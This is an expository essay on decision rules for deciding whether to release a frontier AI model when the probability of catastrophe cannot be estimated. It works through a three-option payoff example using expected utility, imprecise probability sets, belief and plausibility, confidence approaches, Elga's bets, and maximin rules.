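# Decision rules for releasing an AI model when the probability of catastrophe cannot be estimated

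## The release decision and the missing probability

A developer that has finished training a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its day, must decide whether to sell access to everyone, admit a few vetted users, or keep the model in-house. A regulator with the power to block a release faces much the same choice. The benefits are fairly easy to list, and include revenue, useful work and faster research. Some of the possible harms are enormous. The model might help an attacker build a biological weapon, or its operators might lose control of it. Other dangerous industries estimate how likely the large harm is, weigh it against the benefit and act on the result, but nobody can produce an estimate for a frontier model that a sceptical colleague would have to accept.

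Decision theory, the study of how to choose when the consequences are uncertain, offers several rules for cases where the probability of catastrophe cannot be estimated. Some replace the single probability with a range. Others drop probabilities and compare worst outcomes, or set a fixed limit on danger, or look for an option that does tolerably well whatever happens. These rules can favour different options for the same model, so a developer has to choose a rule before deciding whether to release it.

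### Options, states and expected utility

An *option* is an action the decision maker can take, and a *state* is a way the world might be that they cannot control. An option and a state together determine an *outcome*. The outcome's *utility*, or *payoff*, is a number for how good it is. Suppose a developer has three options and there are two possible states. In the state "safe", the model does no serious harm whoever uses it. In the state "dangerous", access to the model leads to a catastrophe, which is smaller if access is narrow.

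| Option | Payoff if safe | Payoff if dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | 10 | −1000 |
| Limited release to vetted users | 6 | −100 |
| Withholding | 0 | 0 |

The units are invented for illustration, but the proportions matter. A catastrophe after full release is a hundred times as bad as a successful full release is good. Limited release keeps a little over half the benefit and cuts the worst loss to a tenth. Withholding scores zero in both states, assuming that the model does no harm inside the company and that no competitor releases an equally dangerous one a month later. Both assumptions make withholding look better than it is.

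The standard rule is to maximise *expected utility*: multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability, add up the products for each option, and take the option with the highest total. Write p for the probability that the model is dangerous, so that 1 − p is the probability that it is safe. Then:

- full release has expected utility 10(1 − p) − 1000p = 10 − 1010p;
- limited release has 6(1 − p) − 100p = 6 − 106p;
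- withholding has 0.

A *break-even probability* is the value of p at which two options tie. Full and limited release tie when 10 − 1010p = 6 − 106p, which gives p = 4/904, or about 0.44%. Limited release and withholding tie at p = 6/106, or about 5.7%. Full release is best below 0.44%, limited release between 0.44% and 5.7%, and withholding above 5.7%. With a point estimate of 0.1%, full release scores 8.99 and limited release scores 5.89, so the developer should release the model to everyone.

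The developer only needs to know where p falls relative to two break-even points, so a rough estimate would often be enough. But even a rough estimate is hard to get.

### Risk, ambiguity and deep uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the decision maker knows the probabilities, as a casino does, from uncertainty, where they are unknown. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), a paper on analysing the dangers of frontier AI, describes Knight's uncertainty as a condition in which people can list the possible events but cannot attach probabilities to them. Economists now usually call this *ambiguity*, meaning that the decision maker does not know which probability distribution is right. *Deep uncertainty* is broader and covers any situation in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the model that connects actions to consequences,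 the probabilities, or the value of the outcomes.

Carpenter and colleagues think that frontier AI is a harder case than Knight's, because analysts cannot list all the possible events. They compare it with a new drug. A regulator who worries about liver damage knows what it looks like, how to test for it and roughly how serious it is, but not how often a given dose causes it. Nobody has a comparable description of a biological weapon designed with AI help, let alone of harms that no one has yet imagined. The three-option example assumes more knowledge than this, because its "dangerous" column groups all such events, imagined or not, into one state with one payoff per option, and leaves only p unknown.

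### Why no credible figure exists for one release

The most familiar way to estimate p is to count past cases. Car insurers do this with accident records for similar drivers, and the method works because the next driver resembles the previous ones. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) review the comparison classes people have proposed for extinction from AI: animal extinctions, the industrial revolution, and accidents with mass deaths. They argue that none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

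Many past model releases have passed without a catastrophe, but they are weak evidence that p is low. To be 95% confident that p is below 0.44%, a developer would need about 675 earlier releases, all of them free of catastrophe and all as likely to cause one as the new model. The second condition is harder to meet, because developers release a new frontier model for abilities that the old ones lacked, and those new abilities are what worry people.

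The other way is to derive p from a theory of how the harm comes about. Narayanan and Kapoor give asteroid impacts as a case where this works, because astronomers can use physics to extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to large ones that nobody has seen. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach in nuclear engineering. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 broke a reactor accident down into component failures, assigned a probability to each and combined them through a logical diagram. This method requires engineers to list in advance the ways the machine can fail, and no such list exists for a general-purpose model used by millions of people.

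Developers test their models for dangerous abilities, but Jackson and colleagues insist that an ability is a source of risk, not a measure of it. A test may show that a model can find a flaw in a company's software, but p also depends on whether an attacker will use it for that, against which target, with what defences in the way and at what cost. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act requires developers to model such risks with "state of the art" methods, but there is no agreement on which methods qualify. Researchers have begun to build quantitative models, mostly for cyberattacks, by splitting an attack into steps and asking experts to estimate each one. These models produce intervals based on unreliable inputs, because experts struggle to judge a step for which they have no data. Most of the models also treat the steps as independent for lack of a better option, since even ten parameters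 have forty-five pairwise correlations to estimate.

### What the published estimates measure

Many people have still published estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and surveys, reports in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) that its experts put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave 25% at a public event, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, puts the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026), a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, believes there is "about a 50% chance we all die" because of smarter-than-human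 AI.

Some of this spread comes from people answering different questions. Amodei's 25% was for things going "really, really badly", with no date and no mention of extinction, although the Forecasting Research Institute's own post describes it as a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades. The institute's experts were judging an event in which AI directly causes more than 10% of the people alive to die within five years. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute's report on its survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance of a smaller event, an AI-driven one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. California's law on frontier developers, SB 53, sets its threshold for catastrophic risk near the smaller event, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A developer that looks up "the probability of catastrophe" could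 therefore find 2% or 62% from the same panel for the same year, depending on the definition.

Yet experts disagree even when they answer the same question. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed a survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave their probability of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment from AI. The median was 5%, and the middle 90% of the answers ran from 0% to 70%. Discussion does not resolve the disagreement either. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2022 tournament whose participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. At the end, the median AI expert put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median among superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, was 0.38%.

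AI models' estimates vary far less than people's, so a developer might consider asking models instead. When Kauk put the survey question to 241 language models, the median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. But 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models probably repeat what people have published. The Forecasting Research Institute polls four frontier models on its own catastrophe question, and their answers for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. In the release example, a break-even point still falls within that range.

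A larger obstacle is that these figures all concern AI as a whole over years or decades, while the release decision concerns one model now. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Hubinger made this distinction, calling current risks low and placing the 10% in the future. To use such a figure, a developer must decide how much of the total risk to attribute to this release. Suppose the total is 10% over a decade. If it is spread evenly over a hundred releases, each carries a risk of about 0.1%, and full release is best. If this model alone accounts for half the total, p is 5% and limited release is best. If it accounts for all of it, the developer should withhold the model. The same 10% is therefore compatible with every option, and nobody has a method for dividing it among releases.

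### Should such numbers guide the decision at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on these estimates because, without past cases or a theory, a forecast is a guess. Geoffrey Hinton, who has himself put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, says in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess". Guesses can still be useful if the person guessing has a good record, but the essay shows that no record could be good enough when the event is rare.

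Imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. One always reports it. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. Under the logarithmic score, a common measure of accuracy, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster scores better. The two differ on about one event in a hundred, and on those events by about 0.01 points, so the average gap is around 0.0001. Chance variation in the scores is far larger and shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so roughly 1/0.0001² forecasts are needed. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it takes about a trillion.

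This is a practical problem in the release example, because full release is best only when p is below 0.44%. A forecaster who never goes below 1% would never favour it, a more accurate colleague sometimes would, and a developer could not tell from their track records which of the two to hire. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that an AI model matched superforecasters on its benchmark in July 2026, but the benchmark measures skill on questions whose answers become known, so the result is little evidence of accuracy on very unlikely events.

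Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published probability estimates tend to be too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to go into AI research, and the logarithmic score gives an unlimited penalty to a forecast of zero if the event happens but barely penalizes overestimates of rare events. They warn, too, about how expected utility treats a tiny probability of a gigantic loss. In the example, someone who counts all future generations might multiply the two catastrophe payoffs by a thousand. Limited release then has higher expected utility than full release once the probability of catastrophe exceeds about 0.0004%, so the choice of payoff almost determines the decision.

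But their case rests on the political premise that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They say forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers, so the argument applies far more to regulators than to developers. Regulators may well be involved, since the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute survey saw a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an initial release on safety grounds by 2030. The premise is contestable even for regulators. A release exposes millions of people, without their consent, to a danger whose size reasonable people dispute, and it is not obvious why only those who want to stop it should bear the burden of proof.

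In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Matthew Tokson (2024) argues that the parts of an extinction scenario do have precedents: narrow systems already outperform people, some systems have pursued the wrong goal, and species have died out when a more capable one arrived. One can estimate the probability of each part and multiply. This is a fair reply to the claim that history offers no evidence at all, but it does not give a developer a usable p. If each of three components is uncertain by a factor of ten, their product is uncertain by a factor of up to a thousand. Tokson's other argument, which seems stronger to methodical sceptics and enthusiasts alike, is that governments have long acted on climate change and pandemics without precise probabilities, so the lack of one cannot by itself be a reason to do nothing.

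Bayesians treat a probability as a degree of belief, which a person can have about any event, however unprecedented. On their view, a developer who refuses to name p still implies one by choosing whether to release. With the payoffs above, a developer who releases fully is acting as if p were below 0.44%, and one who withholds is acting as if it were above 5.7%. Bayesians therefore think it better to state the number and let others criticise it. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that unique events can in principle have probabilities, but they object that the ones given for AI catastrophe lack support. Yet they make such a judgement themselves when they write that restrictions on AI development are "likely to increase x-risk", the risk they consider impossible to estimate.

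However, the reply's inference from choice to probability holds only for someone who maximises expected utility. A developer who withholds a model because withholding has the least bad worst outcome need not have any view about p. Even where the inference holds, it derives the probability from the decision, so it can't help a developer who has yet to decide. Irving, who says the 50% is not precise, concludes that people will have to act before the disagreements are resolved.

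### A range in place of a number

Suppose, then, that the evidence about one particular model rules out very little. Its developer can defend the claim that p lies somewhere between 0.01% and 10%, a factor of a thousand from end to end, and nothing narrower. Expected utilities across that range look like this:

| p | Full release | Limited release | Withholding | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
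| 0.01% | 9.90 | 5.99 | 0 | Full release |
| 0.1% | 8.99 | 5.89 | 0 | Full release |
| 1% | −0.10 | 4.94 | 0 | Limited release |
| 10% | −91.00 | −4.60 | 0 | Withholding |

Each of the three options is best for some probabilities in the range. Using the midpoint does not settle the choice, because the midpoint can be calculated in more than one way. The ordinary average of the two ends is about 5%, which makes limited release best. The geometric mean, a natural choice for a quantity uncertain by factors of ten, is about 0.32%, which makes full release best. The evidence does not favour either average, so a developer who picks one has chosen between limited and full release without learning anything about the model. The alternative is to keep the whole range as a set of probabilities and ask what a decision maker can still conclude from it.

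## Replacing one probability with a set

A developer who keeps the whole range from 0.01% to 10% is using a *set of probabilities*, or credal set, which contains every probability distribution that the evidence does not rule out. This approach is called imprecise probability. The philosopher Isaac Levi defended it from the 1970s on, and the statistician Peter Walley popularized the name in a 1991 book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee in which each member holds one precise opinion and the whole committee represents one person's beliefs.

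Levi thought that someone can understand the evidence perfectly well and conclude that any exact probability would be arbitrary. He did not think that people have an exact probability in mind and merely fail to identify it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* retells an example by Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin that makes the same point with three tennis matches. In the first, the players are equally good. In the second, the person judging knows nothing about either player. In the third, one player is far better, but the person does not know which. Someone who has to give a single probability that the first server wins will say 50% for each match. With a set of probabilities, they can say "about 50%" for the first match, "almost anything" for the second, and "very high or very low" for the third.

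### Lower and upper probabilities

An event's *lower probability* is the lowest probability that any member of the set gives it, and its *upper probability* is the highest. These are 0.01% and 10% for "dangerous", and 90% and 99.99% for "safe", since an event's upper probability is one minus the lower probability of its opposite.

Both figures can be read as betting rates. Suppose a ticket pays $1,000 if the model turns out to be dangerous. Someone whose probability is exactly 1% values the ticket at $10, and will buy it for less or sell it for more. A developer who uses the whole range will buy only below $0.10, where the ticket is a bargain even at the lower probability, and will sell only above $100. At any price in between, the developer refuses both. Someone with a single probability cannot refuse both, because when one side of a bet has a negative expected value, the other side has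 a positive one.

The philosopher Jon Williamson objects that these refusals reveal little about what a person believes, since people can turn down bets to hold out for better odds. Mark Kaplan answers that a person forced to name a probability will name one, but being forced doesn't give them a reason for that number. Kaplan's point seems more important for a release decision, where the number would determine whether the model is released.

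The set also lets the developer compare the options at each probability, which can rank them even when their ranges of expected utility overlap. Suppose new tests narrowed the range of p to between 1% and 10%. The expected utility of full release would then lie between −91 and −0.10, and that of limited release between −4.60 and 4.94. These intervals overlap, so they are not enough to rank the options. But p is the same for both options, and limited release does better at every value from 1% to 10%. The developer can therefore rule out full release without knowing p.

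### Where the set comes from

One way to build a set of probabilities is to start from the data, add only defensible assumptions, and accept whatever range results. Economists call this partial identification. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, contrasts it with "incredible certitude", his term for exact predictions that rest on assumptions nobody can support. He argues that people make such predictions because both the scientific community and the public reward strong conclusions.

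Suppose a developer reviews 1,000 suspicious conversations with an earlier model. Reviewers judge that 9 were real attempts to get help with a weapon and 891 were harmless, but they cannot classify the other 100. The share of real attempts is therefore between 0.9% and 10.9%. To report a single figure of 1%, the developer would have to assume that the unclear conversations contain the same share of real attempts as the clear ones. That is doubtful, because people planning an attack have good reason to be unclear. Reviewing a million conversations would not narrow the range if a tenth of them stayed unclear.

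Not knowing how two events are connected also produces a range of probabilities. Suppose a catastrophe requires an attempted attack, with a probability of 5%, and a failure of the model's safeguards, with a probability of 8%. Multiplying the two gives 0.4%, just under the break-even point of 0.44%, so full release is best. Multiplying assumes that attempts and failures are independent, but the people who attempt an attack may mostly be those who have found a way around the safeguards. Without that assumption, the probability of both events can be anything from zero to 5%, the smaller of the two figures. Limited release is best over most of that range, and withholding is never best. Most quantitative models of AI risk treat the steps of an attack as independent, so an assumption made for convenience may be settling the choice between full and limited release.

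When the evidence consists of expert opinions, the simplest set contains every expert's distribution. Averaging the distributions into one can contradict something all the experts agree on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two experts who both regard two events as independent. One gives each event a probability of 1/3 and the other gives each 2/3, so they put the chance of both events at 1/9 and 4/9, which averages to 5/18. But the average for each event alone is 1/2, so if the events were independent, the chance of both would be 1/4. The average therefore treats the events as linked, which neither expert believes. Levi nevertheless wanted the set to include every weighted average of its members, because he saw each one as a possible way to settle the experts' disagreement.

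These methods don't help with harms that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team regularly write detailed catastrophe scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. American insurers already do something like this for terrorism. In 2024 a federal programme asked them to estimate their losses from a car bomb laced with radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta. Such exercises can identify more harms, but a probability range based on them still omits any that nobody has thought of.

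### Belief and plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes a closely related pair of numbers. It illustrates them with a six-sided die that has three sides in view, one with a star and two blank. *Belief* in a star is the strength of the evidence for it, which is 1/6 because only one side certainly has a star. *Plausibility* is what remains after subtracting the evidence against a star from 1, which is 4/6 because only two sides certainly lack one. The gap of 3/6 is ignorance. Someone asked for a single probability might reasonably say 1/3, since one of the three visible sides has a star, but that answer would not show that half the die is hidden.

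The two terms come from a theory of evidence developed by Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer. Belief in this sense is always the lower probability of some set of probabilities, so the die can also be described by such a set, in which the chance of a star ranges from 1/6 to 4/6.

Lohn would like experts on AI risk to give three numbers that add up to one: their confidence that a catastrophe will happen, their confidence that it will not, and their ignorance. For the die, these are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Dividing the confidence in an event by the total confidence for and against it gives the ordinary probability, here 1/3. Lohn applies this to a study in which sceptics put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and concerned experts put it at 25%. Both groups could be 0.05% confident that a catastrophe will happen. The sceptics would then be about 50% confident that it will not and 50% ignorant,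 while the concerned experts would be 0.15% confident that it will not and 99.8% ignorant. The groups would therefore disagree only about the evidence against a catastrophe. Nobody asked either group for all three numbers, so this is only a possibility.

If these were judgements about one release, the sceptics' 0.1% would favour full release and the concerned experts' 25% would favour withholding. But the ranges from belief to plausibility would run from 0.05% to about 50% for the sceptics and from 0.05% to almost 100% for the concerned experts. Each range contains both break-even points that matter, 0.44% and 5.7%. People who seem to want opposite decisions might therefore have evidence that leaves the same three options open.

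Combining the experts is harder. Lohn takes two who are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. If they assign the rest to ignorance, their combined evidence gives a belief of 32% and a plausibility of 100%. If they instead assign the remaining 85% and 80% to no catastrophe, multiplying their figures gives 0.03 for agreement on catastrophe, 0.68 for agreement on no catastrophe and 0.29 for conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so belief is 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance. Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. For experts who have read the same articles, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which works more like an average. The table applies the release payoffs to each result, treating belief and plausibility as the ends of a range for p.

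| What the rest of each expert's confidence is | Method | Belief | Plausibility | Best option in that range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 32% | 100% | Withholding |
| Confidence in no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% | Limited release |
| Confidence in no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% | Limited release or withholding |
| Confidence in no catastrophe | Logarithmic pooling | 17% | 17% | Withholding |

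Either expert's figure alone would favour withholding, but combining the two under Dempster's rule favours limited release. Lohn admits that this variety of results is an important shortcoming, and warns that belief and plausibility do not always bound the probability when conflicting opinions are combined. The brief's practical advice is to ask every expert two more questions, how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is and how strong the evidence against it is. This advice does not depend on the arithmetic, and a developer could start following it immediately.

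### Which options survive

Using a set of probabilities requires a rule for choosing between options. Under Levi's rule, *E-admissibility*, an option is acceptable if it has the highest expected utility under at least one probability in the set. Walley favoured the more permissive *maximality*, which rejects an option only if a single alternative has higher expected utility under every probability in the set.

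With the range from 0.01% to 10%, all three options are E-admissible, since each is best at some probability in the range. An option that is best at some probability cannot be worse than another option at every probability, so all three are also maximal.

The two rules can disagree when the set has gaps. Suppose it contains only two experts' estimates, 0.1% and 10%. Full release is best at 0.1% and withholding is best at 10%, so limited release, the compromise, is not E-admissible. It is still maximal, because it beats withholding at 0.1% and full release at 10%. It becomes E-admissible if the set also includes the weighted averages of the two estimates, as Levi wanted.

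Neither rule requires the developer to claim more knowledge than they have, but each gives only a list of acceptable options, without ranking them. This differs from indifference, because someone who is indifferent between two options will take whichever becomes slightly better. Here, all three options would still be acceptable if the payoff of a safe limited release rose from 6 to 7. Levi allowed the decision maker to choose among the acceptable options on further grounds, such as how bad each one's worst outcome is, but those grounds then determine the choice. E-admissibility would be useless as a regulatory standard in this case, because a company that wanted to release the model and an official who wanted to stop it could both satisfy it.

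The rules are more useful for deciding what to investigate. If researchers could lower the top of the range from 10% to 5%, withholding would no longer be the best option anywhere in the range, because it is best only above 5.7%. Raising the bottom from 0.01% to 0.3%, a thirtyfold change, would not affect the choice. A developer with a limited budget for safety research should therefore spend it where a result could move an end of the range past a break-even point.

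### Larger sets for higher stakes

The decision theorist Brian Hill lets the size of the set depend on the importance of the decision. In his *confidence approach*, a person holds several nested ranges and has more confidence in the wider ones. Someone might be fairly sure that a probability lies between 30% and 50% and very sure that it lies between 20% and 60%. The person also has a fixed policy, which Hill calls cautiousness, for how much confidence a decision requires at given stakes. They then apply a rule for sets to the narrowest range that provides the required confidence. Gärdenfors and Sahlin proposed a forerunner in 1982, in which the decision maker ignores any probability whose reliability falls below a threshold that varies with the circumstances.

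*Making confident decisions with model ensembles* (Roussos, Bradley and Frigg, 2021) applies the approach to hurricane insurance. Insurers buy forecasts from firms that run many models at once, 13 in one leading case. The models' scientific assumptions sometimes contradict each other. The usual practice is to take a weighted average, but some insurers told the researchers that they distrust the average and raise it by an arbitrary factor.

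In a simplified example, ten models put the chance that a hurricane strikes a certain city in a given year between 0.61% and 0.92%, with a weighted average of 0.72%. An insurer wants the lowest safe price for a contract that pays $100,000 if the hurricane strikes. Holding the money in reserve costs $5,000, so the average gives a price of $5,720. Doubling the probability as a safety margin gives $6,440. Under the confidence approach, the insurer judges the stakes moderately high and therefore requires a probability range in which it has medium confidence. That range is 0.68% to 0.76%, and pricing at the top of it gives $5,760. Allowing for uncertainty this way adds $40 to the price, compared with $720 for the arbitrary doubling.

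In the release example, suppose a developer has low confidence that p lies between 0.1% and 0.4%, medium confidence that it lies between 0.05% and 3%, and high confidence that it lies between 0.01% and 10%. E-admissibility permits only full release at low confidence, full or limited release at medium, and all three options, including withholding, at high. Higher stakes therefore leave the developer with more permissible options but don't make it more cautious. Hill's approach leads to caution only if it is combined with a cautious rule. Roussos and colleagues use maxmin expected utility, which judges each option by its lowest expected utility over the set. Under that rule, the developer would choose full release at low confidence, limited release at medium and withholding at high.

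A developer that adopted the approach would have to publish several ranges for p, with the evidence for each, and decide in advance how much confidence each level of stakes requires, so it could not later relax the standard for a model it was eager to sell. If the approach were combined with maxmin expected utility and the stakes called for high confidence, the developer would need a high-confidence range for p with an upper end below 5.7% to justify a limited release, and below 0.44% to justify a full release.

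Probably no one could meet that burden today. Hurricane modellers have records of about 300 storms and still disagree. *Making confident decisions with model ensembles* considers a worst case in which even the widest range the models support deserves only low confidence. A high-stakes decision then requires a wider range, which in the extreme runs from 0% to 100%. A frontier AI model that might cause a catastrophe fits this worst case fairly well. With a range of 0% to 100%, a developer following maxmin expected utility would withhold every model with the example's payoffs, and ordinary updating on later evidence could not narrow the range.

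How to measure the stakes is also a problem. Roussos and colleagues use the worst possible outcome for simplicity, though Hill has discussed other measures. In the release example, the worst outcome is −1000, from full release. At those stakes the developer's policy requires high confidence, and withholding beats limited release. If the developer rules out full release at the start, the worst outcome becomes −100, and its policy might require only medium confidence. The range is then 0.05% to 3%, and limited release beats withholding. The developer's choice between these two options would thus depend on whether it had formally considered full release, even if it was never going to choose it.

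### Elga's two bets

Some philosophers think that the whole approach is a mistake. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person always has exact probabilities. His argument uses two bets on some claim, for example that it will rain tomorrow:

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it does not.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it does not.

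Someone offers you Bet A and, right after you decide, Bet B. You know in advance that both offers are coming, you care only about money, and you learn nothing about the weather between the two offers. Taking both bets earns $5 for certain and refusing both earns nothing, so refusing both is irrational.

A person with an exact probability will never refuse both, because Bet A is worth taking whenever the chance of rain is below 60% and Bet B whenever it is above 40%. But if your probabilities range from 10% to 80%, E-admissibility permits you to refuse Bet A, because refusing it is best if the chance of rain is 70%, and to refuse Bet B, because refusing it is best if the chance is 20%. The rule therefore lets you turn down a certain $5 by refusing the bets one at a time.

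For example, a company might withhold a model because it could be dangerous, which makes sense if p is above 5.7%. A week later, it might decline to pay for public defences against such models because they could well be safe, which makes sense if p is below, say, 1%. The range contains probabilities that would justify each decision, but no single probability would justify both.

Elga considers and rejects several ways to repair the theory. One is to use the midpoint of the range, but evidence too poor to support an exact probability also seems too poor to support an exact betting price. Another is to let each decision narrow the range, so that refusing Bet A commits you to thinking that rain is likely. But then choosing to wear a raincoat would have to change your opinion about the weather. The most natural repair is to judge whole plans, since taking both bets beats refusing both whatever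 the chance of rain. Elga answers that someone who has refused Bet A and someone who never heard of it face the same consequences when they consider Bet B, so rationality cannot require one of them to take it and leave the other free to refuse.

In 2012 Elga withdrew part of the argument, conceding in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that someone who follows maxmin expected utility and thinks ahead will take both bets. They foresee that after taking Bet A they will also take Bet B, because it turns a possible loss into a certain gain. They also foresee that if they refuse Bet A, they will refuse Bet B too. A certain $5 is better than nothing, so they take Bet A. But maxmin expected utility sometimes requires a person to pay to avoid relevant information.

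Other critics reject the demand itself. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* (2014), shows that at least one rule for sets satisfies a slightly weaker version of Elga's principle, and argues that Elga gives no reason to insist on the stronger one. Bradley and Steele, in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014), hold that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that a rule may legitimately permit refusing both bets without recommending it. Levi had accepted long before that someone may refuse both, because he thought a rational person need not use the same probability in two separate decisions.

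Levi's answer is hard to believe in Elga's own example, where the person knows in advance that the free money is coming. Elga's argument is nonetheless weaker against a developer than against his ideal bettor, because it relies on someone who cares only about money and has no reason to keep to a plan. A company can write down a policy, have its board adopt it and discipline staff who ignore it, so it can judge whole plans and carry them out. Even if Elga were right, his conclusion would not help a developer much, because a developer told that it must have an exact probability would still have no way of finding out which one.

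### Are the ends of the range any easier to defend?

Evidence that cannot justify p = 1% may not justify a range from exactly 0.01% to exactly 10% either. A developer that is also uncertain about the ends of the range could use a set of sets, and so on without limit. Williamson calls this the "uncertainty escalator" and recommends using a single probability. The developer could instead assign probabilities to the members of the set, but using them to take an average produces a single number again. Lohn similarly admits that belief and plausibility are still attempts to "quantify the unknowable".

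The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a decision maker should make the description of their uncertainty only as complicated as the decision requires, just as someone working out the path of a cannonball can ignore the moon, even though it matters for predicting tides. This reply works well for E-admissibility and maximality in the release example, because both rules leave all three options open for any range that starts below 0.44% and ends above 5.7%. It therefore makes no difference whether the true limits of the evidence are 0.01% and 10% or 0.2% and 40%. The choice is more sensitive to a point estimate, since moving it from 0.4% to 0.5% changes the best option.

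But the ends of the range matter little under this rule only because it leaves so much undecided. Under maxmin expected utility, the developer chooses whichever option is best if the probability of catastrophe is at the top of the range, so raising the upper end from 5% to 6% changes the choice from limited release to withholding the model. The evidence for the upper end is also the weakest, because it has to cover catastrophes that no one has yet described.

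## Choosing by the worst case, or by a mix of worst and best

Maxmin expected utility grew out of an older rule that uses no probabilities. The statistician Abraham Wald studied the older rule in the 1940s, and economists call it *maximin*: find the worst outcome of each option, then choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, write it as

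max over c in C of [ min over s in S of w(c, s) ],

where C is the set of options, S is the set of states the decision maker considers possible, and w(c, s) is the payoff of option c in state s.

In the release example, the worst outcomes are −1000 for full release, −100 for limited release and 0 for withholding, so a developer who follows maximin withholds the model. The payoffs in the safe state don't affect the choice, so the developer would still withhold if a safe limited release were worth 6 million instead of 6. The developer would also withhold if the worst outcome of limited release were −1 instead of −100, because maximin rules out any option that could end in a loss when another option guarantees zero.

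The statistician Leonard Savage complained in 1951 that Wald's rule was too pessimistic, and suggested minimising regret instead. Nearly everyone agrees that the first step is to discard any *dominated* option, meaning one for which some other option does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Dominitz and Manski do not think decision theory can settle which rule to apply after that, because they think there are reasonable ways to choose but no best one.

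The decision maker has to list the possible states before applying any rule. A list can be too short, leaving out states that nobody knows enough to exclude, or too long, including states despite credible evidence against them. Maximin is especially sensitive to long lists, because a single state can determine the choice. Suppose the developer adds a third state, in which thieves steal the model from the company's servers and cause a catastrophe of −1000 whatever the developer decided about release. Every option now has the same worst outcome, so maximin no longer favours any of them. The developer could break the tie by comparing second-worst outcomes, which again favours withholding, but that is a different rule from Wald's.

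### The lowest expected utility

In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986, usually cited by its 1989 journal version), Gilboa and Schmeidler kept the worst case but looked for it among probabilities instead of states. They started from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Two urns each hold 100 balls, some red and some black. Urn A has 50 of each, and nobody knows the mixture in urn B. A bet on the colour of one ball pays $100 if it wins. Many people don't care which colour they bet on, but they prefer either bet on urn A to either bet on urn B. No single probability explains this, because red and black in urn B would both need a chance below 50%.

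Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation is that people know too little about urn B to settle on one probability, so they consider a set of probabilities and value each bet at its lowest expected utility. If the set covers 40 to 60 black balls, a bet on either colour is worth $40 in urn B and $50 in urn A.

They then worked out which conditions on a person's preferences are equivalent to choosing this way. An *act*, in their terms, is an option whose result in each state may itself be a lottery with known odds. This lets a person mix two acts, for example by tossing a coin to decide which one to take. There are six conditions:

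- **Weak order.** The person can compare any two acts, and the comparisons are consistent: if f is at least as good as g, and g as good as h, then f is at least as good as h.
- **Continuity.** If f is better than g and g is better than h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and some other mixture of them is worse.
- **Monotonicity.** An act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall.
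- **Non-degeneracy.** The person is not indifferent between all acts.
- **Certainty independence.** Someone who prefers f to g also prefers a mixture of f and h to the same mixture of g and h, and vice versa, as long as h gives the same result in every state.
- **Uncertainty aversion.** If f and g are equally good, any mixture of the two is at least as good as either.

A person's preferences meet all six conditions exactly when there are a non-constant utility function u and a closed, convex set K of probability distributions such that the person ranks every act f by

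min over P in K of E_P[u(f)],

the lowest expected utility of f under any distribution in K. Only one such set fits the person's preferences.

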